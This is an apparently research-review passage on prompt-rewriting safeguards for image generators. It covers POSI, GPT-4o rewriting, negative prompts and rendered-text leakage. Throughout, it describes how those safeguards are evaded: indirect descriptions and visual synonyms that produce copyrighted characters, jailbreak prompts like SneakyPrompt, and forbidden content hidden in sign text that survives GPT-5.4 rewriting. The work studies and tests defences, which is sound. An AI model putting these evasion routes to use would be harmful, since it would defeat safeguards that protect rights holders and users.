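POSI needed about seven hours of training on a graphics processor, plus the paired prompts. A simpler option is to tell a capable language model what to avoid. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024) used this option as a baseline in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*. Their own method adjusts the generator's inputs instead of the prompt's wording. For the baseline, they told GPT-4o to make each prompt appropriate while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, listed the forbidden subjects, and gave two of POSI's published rewrites as examples.

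They tested the baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 331 prompts from the I2P collection, chosen because they are labeled there as producing inappropriate images more than 90% of the time. For each prompt, they generated ten images and kept the safest one.

| Measure | No rewriting | Rewriting by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Images that Q16 flagged | 43% | 5% |
| Images that at least two of four vision-language models flagged | 31% | 9% |
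| CLIP score against the original prompt | 27.3 | 18.3 |

GPT-4o's rewrites were much safer, and the improvement did not depend on Q16, but the CLIP score fell by a third. Some of that fall was unavoidable because Peng and colleagues chose these prompts for their harmful results. The instructions probably made it worse. They forbade suffering, weapons and blood, among other subjects, which covers much of horror, war and crime, so GPT-4o had to remove a great deal even from a mild request.

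These figures don't show whether an instructed model is better than POSI, because Peng and colleagues used harder prompts and kept the safest of ten images, which helps any method. Even without rewriting, this selection reduced the share of images that Q16 flagged from 73% to 43%. They also left GPT-4o's rewriting out of their test on adversarial prompts.

The results do weaken one of Wu and colleagues' reasons for training a rewriter, that a language model working from text alone would still often produce inappropriate images. They based this on GPT-3.5, and a stronger model with a stricter list apparently did well without image feedback. However, an operator can ask GPT-4o to keep more of the request, but can't set the balance precisely with a weight, as in the formula.

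### Content that the safety score misses

A reward for closeness can also work against safety. Suppose one rewrite, $k$, keeps a forbidden element and another, $r$, removes it but is otherwise the same. Leaving out POSI's penalty, the difference in reward is

$$R(k) - R(r) = [S_{\text{safe}}(k) - S_{\text{safe}}(r)] + w\,[S_{\text{close}}(k) - S_{\text{close}}(r)]$$

If the safety score does not recognise the element, the first bracket is zero. The second is usually positive, because the user asked for the element. Keeping the element then scores higher for any positive $w$, so reducing $w$ does not solve the problem.

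Suppose the user in the invented battle scene also wanted a hateful emblem on the shields, and the safety classifier does not recognize it. A version of candidate A with the emblem might still score 0.80 for safety and score 0.75 for closeness. It would beat the version without the emblem at every weight. POSI's ceiling removes the incentive to include the emblem only once closeness reaches 0.31, slightly above the average of about 0.3 that Wu and colleagues report for unmodified Stable Diffusion on I2P.

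For sexual prompts, POSI reduced the share of images that MHSC classified as inappropriate from 48% to 19%, even though it was trained on Q16's score and Q16 is poor at detecting nudity. In a test by Peng and colleagues on a set of images for detecting explicit content, Q16's recall was only 0.26. The paired prompts had already taught the model to tone down sexual requests, and reinforcement learning seems to have made it more cautious in general. For example, one request for a "disturbing and creepy" person became "Soaring into enlightenment, charcoal drawing, sketch", which leaves out the person as well as the creepiness.

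The results for violence support the argument better. The share of inappropriate images fell by 60% when measured with Q16 and NudeNet, but by only 26% when measured with MHSC. POSI may have learned to avoid what Q16 classifies as violent but not other violence, although the two counts also differ in what they include.

Wu and colleagues report no test of POSI against jailbreaks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as a defence against plainly malicious prompts only. *PromptGuard* later tested it on both plainly malicious prompts and jailbreaks with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using MHSC and a second judge, LlavaGuard. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images without a safeguard and with POSI.

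| Prompts | MHSC: none | MHSC: POSI | LlavaGuard: none | LlavaGuard: POSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sexual | 71.2 | 45.2 | 72.2 | 46.2 |
| Ordinary, violent | 30.0 | 18.5 | 43.7 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary, political | 36.2 | 34.7 | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Ordinary, disturbing | 19.5 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion attack, made-up words | 82.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 | 30.7 |
| SneakyPrompt attack, natural words | 52.3 | 31.7 | 53.3 | 34.2 |
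| SneakyPrompt attack, made-up words | 46.2 | 25.1 | 53.8 | 29.7 |

Political content is POSI's most likely weak point, because I2P has no political category and so gave POSI little chance to learn about it. The evidence for this is weak, since political content showed almost no improvement when measured with MHSC, as expected, but fell by about two fifths when measured with LlavaGuard.

POSI eliminated a larger share of the unsafe images produced by MMA-Diffusion's attack prompts, which aim at nudity, than of those produced by ordinary sexual prompts. A likely reason is that made-up words in attack prompts work through the generator's text encoder, and a rewriter that produces normal English tends to drop them. Consistent with this, POSI reduced unsafe images least for the attack that used natural words.

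These attacks test the argument only indirectly, because their wording hides the forbidden content from text filters, while POSI's safety score comes from images. They were also not adaptive, since their designers were trying to get past filters rather than a rewriter. Even so, between a quarter and a third of the images were unsafe with POSI in place.

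## Why descriptions without forbidden names survive rewriting

Users could easily get forbidden pictures from early versions of DALL·E 3 with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI's example is "red liquid" instead of blood. No service could sensibly ban that phrase, but in the right scene it produces an equally gory picture. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness in prompt classifiers and that services need several layers of safeguards.

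A rewriter has the same weakness because it also works on the text. To catch a visual synonym, it has to predict what the generator will draw, and the wording may contain nothing suspicious.

Visual synonyms are one kind of indirect description, meaning wording that evokes a forbidden subject without naming it. Another kind lists the features of a person or character. OpenAI's testers obtained pictures of well-known public figures with keywords that hinted at who they were, and even "a famous pop-star" sometimes produced a real celebrity.

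Before launch, OpenAI collected 500 prompts from the trial that had tended to produce images of public figures and ran them again with all its safeguards in place. Only 0.7% still produced one. Most of this result came from refusals rather than rewriting, since ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts and the image stage refused another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% produced images without a public figure, but OpenAI does not say how many of those results were due to rewriting.

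### An experiment with 50 characters

The best evidence on rewriting itself comes from *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which studies 50 popular copyrighted characters from 18 studios, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. Characters make a good test because no single feature is forbidden. Anyone may draw a plumber, a moustache or a red cap, and the picture becomes a problem only when it combines them.

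For each character, the researchers generated an image and measured two things. The first measure, DETECT, counts the characters that a judge recognised:

$$\text{DETECT} = \sum_{C \in D} d(C, I_C)$$

Here $D$ is the set of 50 characters, $I_C$ is the image made for character $C$, and $d$ is 1 if the judge finds the character in the image and 0 if not. A lower count means better protection. The second measure, CONS, estimates whether the picture still shows roughly what the user wanted:

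$$\text{CONS} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{C \in D} P(\text{yes} \mid I_C, s(C))$$

In this formula, $s(C)$ is a generic description of the character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and $P$ is the probability that a separate model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image matches that description. Images made from the characters' correct names scored about 0.74. Randomly changing three letters in each name lowered the score to 0.33.

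CONS is a lenient measure of fidelity. A picture of an unfamiliar cartoon mouse can score well even when the user asked for Mickey Mouse. Safety and closeness to the request therefore conflict less here than in the reward formula for trained rewriters, and a safeguard can improve both at once.

The judge was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Six of the researchers also labelled 200 images by hand, and GPT-4V matched their majority verdict on 82.5% of them. Its accuracy fell to 69% when the question named a character instead of asking whether the image contained any copyrighted character. An error rate of about one in six is tolerable when comparing a safeguard that lets through 30 characters with one that lets through four, but too high for ranking safeguards that differ by only two or three.

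He and colleagues could not switch OpenAI's rewriter on and off, so they simulated it. They gave GPT-4 a system prompt that users had extracted from ChatGPT, which they changed to stress copyright and keep the rewritten prompts to about 60 words. Its first rule was not to name copyrighted characters or describe them indirectly. GPT-4 was supposed to describe a different character instead, with another colour, hairstyle or defining feature.

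The main tests used Playground v2.5, a downloadable generator, with each character's name as the user's request. Some tests added a negative prompt, a list of things to steer the generator away from as it makes the image. In this table, the negative prompt contains the character's name and ten associated keywords. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Safeguard | Characters detected, out of 50 | CONS |
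|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt only | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting only | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone removed about half of the characters, and adding the negative prompt removed most of the rest. CONS went up with rewriting, probably because the longer prompts described the general type of character in more detail.

The combination also worked on other generators:

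| Generator | Detected without safeguards | Detected with both | CONS without safeguards | CONS with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| VideoFusion (makes videos) | 28.3 | 11.3 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

According to the paper's text, DeepFloyd IF's count fell to 5% of the original, but these figures show a fall to 6% for DeepFloyd IF and 5% for Stable Diffusion XL. The comparison does not include rewriting alone, so the finding that rewriting alone stops only about half of the characters comes from a single generator.

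### The features that stay behind

He and colleagues print the start of GPT-4's rewrite of the prompt "Mario". GPT-4 removed the name and described a character inspired by classic video games as a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. The description still identifies Mario, because GPT-4 broke the rule against indirect description and did not change the colours or any other defining feature.

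ChatGPT's usual rules about adding detail and stating each person's descent and gender probably contributed to the description. The request contained only a name, so GPT-4 had to take the details from what it had learned about Mario. A user trying to get around a ban on the name would have written much the same description.

The generator can recognise the description because it was trained on images with captions. Captions that mention a character also tend to contain certain other words, and the generator learns to associate those words with the character's appearance, even when the name is absent.

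To test this, He and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest 50 keywords for each character, then ranked the keywords by how often they appeared with the character's name in LAION, a large collection of image captions that developers often use for training, and in several collections of ordinary text. The LAION ranking was best at finding keywords that made the generator draw the character. With only the top five LAION keywords as the prompt, Playground v2.5 drew 19.7 of the 50 characters on average, almost as many as with a 60-word description (21.0), and two generic words were enough for Mario.

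Names were much more fragile than descriptions. With one random letter replaced in each name, the generator drew only eight of the characters, and with three replaced it drew one. A description doesn't depend on any one detail, so without the red cap, the moustache and overalls still suggest the same plumber. A rewriter that deletes names therefore removes the part of the request that is easiest to find and disrupt.

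The rewrites that failed to block a character support this explanation. He and colleagues counted how many of each character's top five LAION keywords appeared in the rewritten prompts. Prompts that still produced the character contained 0.667 of them on average, and prompts that did not contained 0.387. The difference is in the expected direction, but even the prompts that produced the character averaged less than one keyword out of five. Either a few words can be enough to produce a character, or the generator also responded to features that the count missed, for instance because GPT-4 had phrased them differently.

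In a second analysis, which did not depend on exact words, the researchers produced 100 rewritten prompts for each character and ranked them by how similar their encoded form was to that of the character's name. The most similar prompts produced 20 of the 50 characters, and the least similar produced 12. An operator could generate several rewrites and send the one least similar to the name, but about a quarter of the characters would still appear. Both analyses are correlational. Deleting the keywords from failed prompts and generating the images again would be a more direct test.

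### Descriptions in commercial services

He and colleagues also sent 60-word descriptions to DALL·E 3 itself. It blocked requests that named a character, but some descriptions passed both the name filter and the rewriter and produced close likenesses. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether image generators would produce six famous characters from descriptions that GPT-4 wrote without their names. For each character, they used 20 descriptions to make 20 images with each commercial service in April 2024. Five people judged whether the images resembled the character. The table gives the percentage of judgements that found a resemblance.

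| Character | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | DALL·E 3 in Microsoft Designer | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Iron Man | 52 | 92 | 93 |
| Hulk | 71 | 84 | 95 |
| Mario | 35 | 45 | 95 |
| Batman | 40 | 43 | 86 |
| Superman | 54 | 71 | 89 |
| Average | 56 | 73 | 93 |

ChatGPT did best of the three services, but more than half of the judgements still went against it. The two services built on DALL·E 3 differed by 17 points on average, so the safeguards and settings around a generator seem to matter. Some of that gap may be chance, since there were 20 images per character. The figures cover each service as a whole, so we can't tell from them how ChatGPT changed the descriptions before passing them on.

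Wang and colleagues got a different result for names than He and colleagues did. When they sent the characters' names to DALL·E 3 through the API, OpenAI's interface for developers, an average of 95% of the judgements were positive. OpenAI acknowledges that the API and ChatGPT had partly different safeguards, so a finding that DALL·E 3 blocks names applies only to the access route tested.

Better generators may be more vulnerable to descriptions because they follow them more closely. In the same study, the average rose from 32% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 54% for the newer Stable Diffusion XL, and the rate for Iron Man rose from 7% to 49%. Both models accept only 77 tokens, so they received shorter descriptions than the commercial services did, and their rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

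### How negative prompts work

A negative prompt changes one part of the usual denoising formula, which researchers call classifier-free guidance. The generator uses it for the noise estimate that it would normally make without any prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c_n) + s\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_n)\,]$$

The new term $c_n$ is the encoded negative prompt, while $c_p$ is still the encoded prompt and $s$ the strength of the guidance. Collecting the terms gives

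$$\tilde{\epsilon} = s\,\epsilon(z_t, c_p) + (1 - s)\,\epsilon(z_t, c_n)$$

He and colleagues used $s = 3$ for Playground v2.5, which gave the estimate for the prompt a weight of 3 and the estimate for the negative prompt a weight of −2. With the more common $s = 7.5$, the weights are 7.5 and −6.5. Whenever $s$ is greater than 1, the second weight is negative, so the image moves away from whatever $c_n$ describes.

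An invented example shows the effect on individual features. Suppose a rewritten prompt pulls the image towards a red cap and towards a wrench, each with a strength of 1. The name "Mario" pulls towards the red cap with a strength of 1.2 and towards the wrench with only 0.2, and the empty prompt pulls towards neither. At $s = 3$, the results are:

| Feature | Without a negative prompt | With "Mario" as the negative prompt |
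|---|---|---|
| Red cap | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 − 2 × 1.2 = 0.6 |
| Wrench | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.6 |

The cap nearly disappears and the wrench stays, so the user gets a plumber who looks less like Mario. Real estimates consist of thousands of numbers that don't correspond neatly to objects, but the negative prompt still weakens the features typical of the character more than it affects the rest of the request.

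The formula also explains why negative prompts work better after rewriting. If the user types "Mario" and the system puts "Mario" in the negative prompt, then $c_p$ and $c_n$ are identical and the expression in square brackets is zero. This leaves only $\epsilon(z_t, c_p)$, the ordinary estimate for "Mario", so the generator still follows the name, but without the amplification that guidance normally adds. Once a rewriter has replaced the name, the two prompts differ, and the bracketed expression can steer the image away from "Mario".

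The results fit this explanation, although He and colleagues did not test it. Using only the character's name as the negative prompt reduced the number of characters by 22% when the user's request was unchanged (from 30.3 to 23.7) and by 46% when it had been rewritten (from 14.3 to 7.7). Adding the ten keywords increased these reductions to 32% and 70%. If the full negative prompt had also achieved only a 32% reduction after rewriting, about ten characters would have remained instead of four.

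The effect of a negative prompt depends heavily on its wording. The phrase "copyrighted character" had no effect on unchanged requests and did not help with rewritten ones, presumably because it doesn't describe any particular appearance. Adding ten keywords for the specific character to that phrase reduced the count for rewritten prompts to 7.0, slightly better than the character's name alone, so the keywords that evoke a character in a description can also be used to suppress it.

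Negative prompts also help when the user never typed a name, which is the kind of request that a rewriter handles worst. He et al. gave the generator 60-word descriptions without rewriting them and put the character's name in the negative prompt. The number of characters that appeared fell from 21.0 to 10.3 and CONS stayed at 0.78, but about a fifth of the 50 characters still appeared.

### Recognising the character

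To use a specific negative prompt, the system must first identify the character to avoid. This is simple if the request contains the name. If it contains only a description, the system has to recognise the character much as a person would. In their main tests, He and colleagues assumed that the system could do this perfectly.

They then tested whether the assumption was realistic, using 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model asked whether each text resembled a copyrighted character flagged 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. Searching a database of character descriptions for similar text flagged 91.3% of the descriptions and 4.4% of the ordinary prompts.

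In practice, false alarms would outnumber real cases. If 10 out of 1,000 requests described a copyrighted character, the language model would flag about nine of them along with 33 ordinary ones. A false alarm does less harm with a negative prompt than with a filter, because the user still gets a picture, steered away from a character that probably wouldn't have appeared anyway.

The test measured whether the system detected that a description resembled some character, but not whether it identified the right character, which a negative prompt also requires.

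Listing every protected character in the negative prompt would avoid having to identify the one being described, but it works much less well than naming that character alone. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion XL with descriptions of Spider-Man. People recognised him in 76.6% of cases without protection, in 42.6% when the negative prompt listed all the protected characters, and in 5.8% when it contained only his name. This is probably because a long list of names produces an average direction that is not especially far from any one of them. The study involved only a few characters, and a commercial service might have to protect thousands.

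Wang and colleagues therefore look for the character in the image. Their system refuses requests that contain a protected name and generates an image from any other request. GPT-4V then compares the image with a list of protected characters, and if it recognises one, the system generates a new image with that name as the negative prompt. Across five characters, this reduced the average rate on Stable Diffusion XL from 63% to 3%, while the average CLIP score fell from 31.7 to 29.7. The method can catch a description that nobody would have suspected, but it has to generate a second image whenever the first fails the check. It can't protect characters missing from the list.

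Some generators also don't let users set a negative prompt. He et al. could not test their combination on DALL·E because it did not allow custom ones. OpenAI could have added negative prompts internally, since it controlled the generator. The formula only applies to diffusion models that make two estimates at each step. A model that makes a single estimate to save time cannot use a negative prompt in this way, and an autoregressive generator such as GPT-4o's would need a different version of the technique.

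### Newer generators

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) tested 14 generators, three downloadable and 11 commercial, on 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. A small language model wrote the descriptions, and another model judged whether each image contained recognisable protected content. On average, prompts with the name produced such content about 50% of the time, and prompts without it did so 27–28% of the time. The generators refused only 7–8% of the prompts without names.

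The rates varied by subject. The table gives the percentage of 60-word descriptions that led to recognisable content, counting refused prompts as failures.

| Generator | Superheroes and villains | Cartoon, comic and manga characters | Video game characters | Logos | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 39 | 15 | 19 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 29 | 38 | 34 | 55 | 15 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 52 | 40 | 31 | 49 | 8 |
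| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 17 | 13 | 19 | 31 | 5 |
| FLUX.1-dev (downloadable) | 59 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| Average of all 14 | 48 | 27 | 28 | 31 | 8 |

GPT Image 1 is newer than DALL·E 3 but produced protected content more often in every category except superheroes. Images of celebrities were the hardest to obtain. Hoag and colleagues suspect that their descriptions of celebrities were too generic, or that developers had removed famous faces during training. A superhero's costume is also easier to describe than a face.

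The results for DALL·E 3 may reflect its rewriter. Its rate was 18% across all prompts, with and without names, and about 18% for 60-word descriptions, averaged over the five categories. Using the name therefore seems to have given little advantage on DALL·E 3, although it nearly doubled the rate for the average generator. A rewriter that turns names into descriptions would have this effect, but so would refusing many of the prompts with names, and Hoag and colleagues could not separate the two.

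The study's percentages are rough because the judge was right on only 68% of a set of labelled images and tended to flag protected content where there was none. But some of the descriptions were poor, including one that gave Wonder Woman golden hair, and a better writer would probably have succeeded more often. The study is good evidence that indirect descriptions still worked on commercial services in 2026, but it provides little evidence of how much rewriting helps.

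Safeguard researchers have started to test for this problem. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), for example, includes descriptions without names among its prompts for removing copyrighted characters.

Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, come closer to repeating the original experiment. They work for the reinsurance company Munich Re. They tested the same 50 characters with Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt, and had people judge the results. Their version of rewriting replaced the character's name with ten keywords, deliberately keeping the identifying features. They combined it with negative prompts and an extra instruction in the prompt asking for an original creation with different shapes, colours and clothing.

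On Stable Diffusion 2, the extra instruction alone reduced the rate of infringing images by 85%, even though the prompt still contained the name. On the other two generators, the reduction was only about 8–10%. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorised the characters more thoroughly. Combining rewriting, a negative prompt and additional instructions worked best on all three, which agrees with He and colleagues. This eliminated infringing images on Stable Diffusion 2, though a few characters still appeared in images from the others.

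The instruction to change clothes and colours also shows why a general rule for rewriters is hard to write. It made Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, different enough to pass, but Pikachu remained recognisable in new clothes and partly new colours, presumably because people know him by his shape. To disguise a character reliably, a rewriter would have to know which features identify that character and replace them, even when the user asked for those features.

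## Text inside the image that the rewriter has to preserve

Someone who asks for a café sign reading "Open until midnight" wants exactly those words on the sign. A rewriter may add lamplight and wet cobblestones, but it should not change the wording. Developers therefore tell their rewriters to preserve rendered text, the words a user wants inside the image.

Black Forest Labs, the company that makes FLUX, instructs the rewriter for FLUX.2 to put any text meant to appear in the image in quotation marks. Its user guide gives the same advice. The rewriter should also invent quoted wording for signs, labels and screens when the user has given none, because the generator otherwise fills them with gibberish. The rewriting instructions in *PromptEnhancer* (2026) also use quotation marks, and those in *CRAFT* (2025) say that quoted words must stay as they are, while the rewriter can rephrase everything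 else. *Lens* (2026) has the strictest rules. Its rewriter may not omit, translate, paraphrase or even correct the required text, because a benchmark will check the image for it.

These rules are sensible for quality, but they prevent the rewriter from changing part of the prompt. Black Forest Labs' instructions for creating images contain no safety rule that would override them, although its instructions for editing existing images include a rule to keep the content PG-13.

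The words in an image can themselves be offensive. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), safeguards that work for visual content fail to stop generators from writing insults, slurs and sexual terms in images, and also make harmless lettering much worse.

The other risk is that the generator takes the words on a sign as a description of the scene and draws what they describe elsewhere in the picture. Li and colleagues call this rendered-text semantic leakage and published the first systematic study of it in October 2026.

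### From the sign to the scene

In three harmless examples, content that the prompt mentioned only in the text to be rendered also appeared in the scene. One prompt asked for a bus station with a large sign about a brown leather suitcase by the door. Another asked for a crowded stadium with an instruction on the scoreboard that "the person" should wear a yellow safety helmet. The third asked for a documentary shot with a subtitle about a drone flying over mountains.

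This can happen because current generators get a single prompt that describes both the scene and the sign in ordinary language, and words in quotation marks can still influence other parts of the picture. Many older methods for drawing text gave the generator the wording separately, for instance with a position or a mask for the characters.

Li and colleagues looked at the unfinished images that FLUX-2-dev produced for 126 requests to see when this influence takes hold. The resemblance between the scene and the meaning of the rendered text peaked at step 20 of denoising, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30. FLUX-2-dev had therefore largely settled the scene before the letters were legible. In images where a dog had leaked into the scene, the model's attention also linked the words on the sign to the area where it drew the dog. These observations come from one model, but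 they fit the explanation that the generator uses the same words to draw both the lettering and the scene.

### How often the words leak

For their main test, the researchers chose 60 harmless goals. Half changed one part of the image, such as adding a dog or giving someone a red jacket, and half changed the whole image, such as setting it on a beach at sunset or making it a watercolour. They put each goal into the rendered text of six requests that did not otherwise mention it, which gave 360 images per generator.

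The judge must not simply read the sign and conclude that the goal is present. The researchers therefore located the lettering with text-recognition software and obscured it. A vision-language model then answered two questions about whether the goal was visible in what remained, each with a score from 0 to 1. An image counted as leaking if

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} > 0.5$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores. In the table, "words rendered" is the share of the requested words that the software could find in the image.

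| Generator | Words rendered | Average leakage score | Goals that leaked in at least one of six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 74% | 0.38 | 71.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 74% | 0.38 | 78.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 57% | 0.54 | 91.7% |
| FLUX-2-dev | 56% | 0.64 | 95.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 92% | 0.73 | 98.3% |
| Nano-Banana-2 (Google) | 94% | 0.67 | 98.3% |

The last column makes leakage look more common than it is, because each goal had six chances to leak. Best-of-six is a reasonable measure for an attacker, who can keep trying. The average score is a better guide to an ordinary request, though it measures the judge's average confidence, not the share of images that leaked.

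The scenes themselves do not explain the result. When Li and colleagues kept a scene and replaced the rendered text with a made-up word or a neutral phrase, none of the scores for the original goal exceeded 0.5. They also calculated a measure that needs no questions:

$$\text{NSL} = \text{sim}(t, x_t) - \frac{\text{sim}(t, x_a) + \text{sim}(t, x_b)}{2}$$

Here $t$ is the rendered text, $x_t$ is the image made with it, and $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the images made with the made-up word and the neutral phrase. The function sim is CLIP similarity, again with the lettering obscured. A positive value means the scene resembles the text more closely when the image contains that text than when it contains other words. The average was positive for all six generators.

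The judge probably misses leakage more often than it reports it falsely. Two of the researchers labelled all 1,440 images from the four downloadable generators, and the judge had a precision of 97% and a recall of 82% against their labels.

Better lettering will not solve leakage, because GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2 wrote the key word correctly in 92% of their strongly leaking images and still drew the thing it named. Poor lettering could be part of the cause in the downloadable generators, which might draw a dog because they failed to write "dog". In their strongly leaking images, the key word was correct only 24% of the time and otherwise misspelled or missing.

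Objects, colours and settings leaked more easily than exact numbers or camera angles, and content leaked more when it suited the scene. Statements and plain descriptions leaked as well as commands, so a filter that looked only for instructions hidden in the rendered text would miss much of the leaked content.

LongCat's low rate may be due to its design. According to *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), its text encoder processes text in quotation marks character by character, which helps the model learn to draw the letters. This may also weaken the link to the meaning of the words, but nobody seems to have tested that. LongCat counted objects correctly in 15 of 18 tries when the main prompt asked for them, yet only one of six counting goals leaked from its rendered text.

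### The rewriting test with GPT-5.4

Li and colleagues tested whether a rewriter would stop harmful content in rendered text by having GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, rewrite two kinds of prompt. The first kind asked for forbidden content directly, with 120 prompts taken from each of five existing collections, including two parts of I2P. For the second kind, the researchers used 120 prompts of their own that described an innocent scene and had forbidden content only in the text to be rendered.

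A prompt counted as unsafe if either of two text classifiers flagged it. Before rewriting, every direct request and 98.3% of the rendered-text prompts counted as unsafe. The four downloadable generators then made images from the rewritten prompts, and an image counted as unsafe if either of two image classifiers flagged it.

| Prompts | Prompts judged unsafe after rewriting | Images judged unsafe after rewriting |
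|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56K, implicit | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| NSFW-56K, explicit | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| 4chan collection | 20.8% | 28.8% |
| I2P, sexual | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| I2P, disturbing, violent or illegal | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| Average of the direct requests | 42.7% | 34.5% |
| Forbidden content in rendered text | 87.5% | 52.5% |

Rewriting reduced the share of unsafe prompts by 57 percentage points for direct requests but by only 11 for rendered text. This gap partly reflects the scoring, because the text classifiers judged the whole prompt without separating the scene from the words on the sign. A prompt could still count as unsafe if GPT-5.4 made the scene harmless but kept the words, so the 87.5% largely measures how often the words were kept.

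The labels on the prompts also poorly predict whether the images are unsafe. After rewriting, the explicit NSFW-56K prompts were more than three times as likely as the 4chan prompts to be labeled unsafe, but the two sets' rates of unsafe images differed by only nine points.

The images are better evidence. The researchers obscured the lettering in them too, so an offensive word on a sign should not have been enough to make an image unsafe. Rendered-text prompts still produced unsafe images more often than direct requests, by 18 points on average, and more often than all five collections on every generator. LongCat, which leaked least in the harmless test, had the second-highest rate of unsafe images at 55%, so its way of encoding quoted text is not a safeguard.

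### Where the gap comes from

The two groups of prompts were not equally well prepared. The direct requests came from collections that other people had made. For the rendered-text prompts, Li and colleagues used feedback from the generators to find wording that worked. They repeated the test without this feedback, and also without rewriting and with a smaller language model, Qwen3-30B, as the rewriter. These are the average shares of unsafe images:

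| Rewriter | Prompts chosen with feedback | Prompts chosen without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B, told to ignore the meaning of rendered text | 72.5% | Not tested |

Without feedback, the rate after GPT-5.4's rewriting was 37.9%, close to the 34.5% for direct requests, so most of the 18-point gap came from the search for effective wording. A similar search might also have raised the rate for direct requests, but the study has no figure for that. The results therefore do not establish that rendered text is inherently much more dangerous. Still, an attacker who can try repeatedly gets unsafe images past this rewriter about half the time.

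The table also shows some benefit from rewriting. GPT-5.4 removed 29% of the unsafe images when the prompts had been chosen with feedback and 39% when they had been chosen without it.

GPT-5.4 toned the prompts down without being instructed to. The researchers adapted their instruction from FLUX-2-dev's template for improving pictures. They instructed GPT-5.4 to preserve the objects, actions, style, mood and other details of the request, and did not mention forbidden content. GPT-5.4 probably toned the prompts down because of its own safety training, since rewriting by Qwen3-30B with the same instruction led to more unsafe images than no rewriting. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a rewriter that is meant to improve image quality and that an operator hopes will also provide some safety. A rewriter with explicit safety rules, or one trained on the safety of its images, might do considerably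 better, particularly if it were allowed to change the words on the sign.

Qwen3-30B's result probably arose because the rewriter itself copied content from the sign into the scene before the generator received the prompt. In 77.5% of its rewritten prompts, words from the rendered text also appeared outside the quotation marks, in the description of the scene. GPT-5.4 did the same in 67.5% of cases. A rewriter that has to add detail will naturally take it from the most specific part of the request, which is often the text on the sign.

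The absolute rates depend a good deal on the automatic judge. Two people labelled 560 of the images, and the judge agreed with one on 81.6% and with the other on 79.1%. The two people agreed with each other on only 78.6%, so the judge did about as well as one could expect. But it flagged 33% of the images as harmful, while one person flagged 38% and the other 53%, so the true share of unsafe images may well be higher than the study reports. The comparison between the two kinds of prompt is more reliable, provided the judge makes similar mistakes on both. Even so, a gap as small as 37.9% versus 34.5% is weak evidence of a real difference.

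A commercial service would also have other safeguards. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI's input check could catch unsafe words on a sign even when the scene is innocent, and its check on the finished image could catch an unsafe picture whatever caused it. Li and colleagues show examples of unsafe images from commercial systems but don't report how often the attack succeeded on those systems. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Google on August 24, 2026, and had received no substantive reply by September 15.

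### Masking the words inside the generator

Li and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, selective semantic masking, relies on the fact that FLUX-2-dev forms the scene before the lettering. For the first 20 denoising steps, the system suppresses the parts of the encoded text to be rendered that matter most for its meaning, then restores them so that the generator can draw the letters.

To find those parts, the researchers experimented with FLUX-2-dev, which encodes a prompt by joining three blocks of 5,120 numbers, each the output of a different layer of a language model. They set one block at a time to zero. Removing the third reduced the share of words rendered by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 and 9 for the first two, and weakened the match between image and prompt the most. The third block therefore seems to hold much of the information about the rendered text. This includes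 what the generator needs for the lettering, so the masking has to stop partway through.

Masking was tested on the 120 harmful rendered-text prompts and on 200 harmless ones, 100 each from TextInVision and CVTG-2K, two benchmarks for drawing text in images.

| Measure | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts whose content leaked into the scene | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| Words rendered, harmful prompts | 76.4% | 77.1% |
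| Words rendered, TextInVision | 98.5% | 95.0% |
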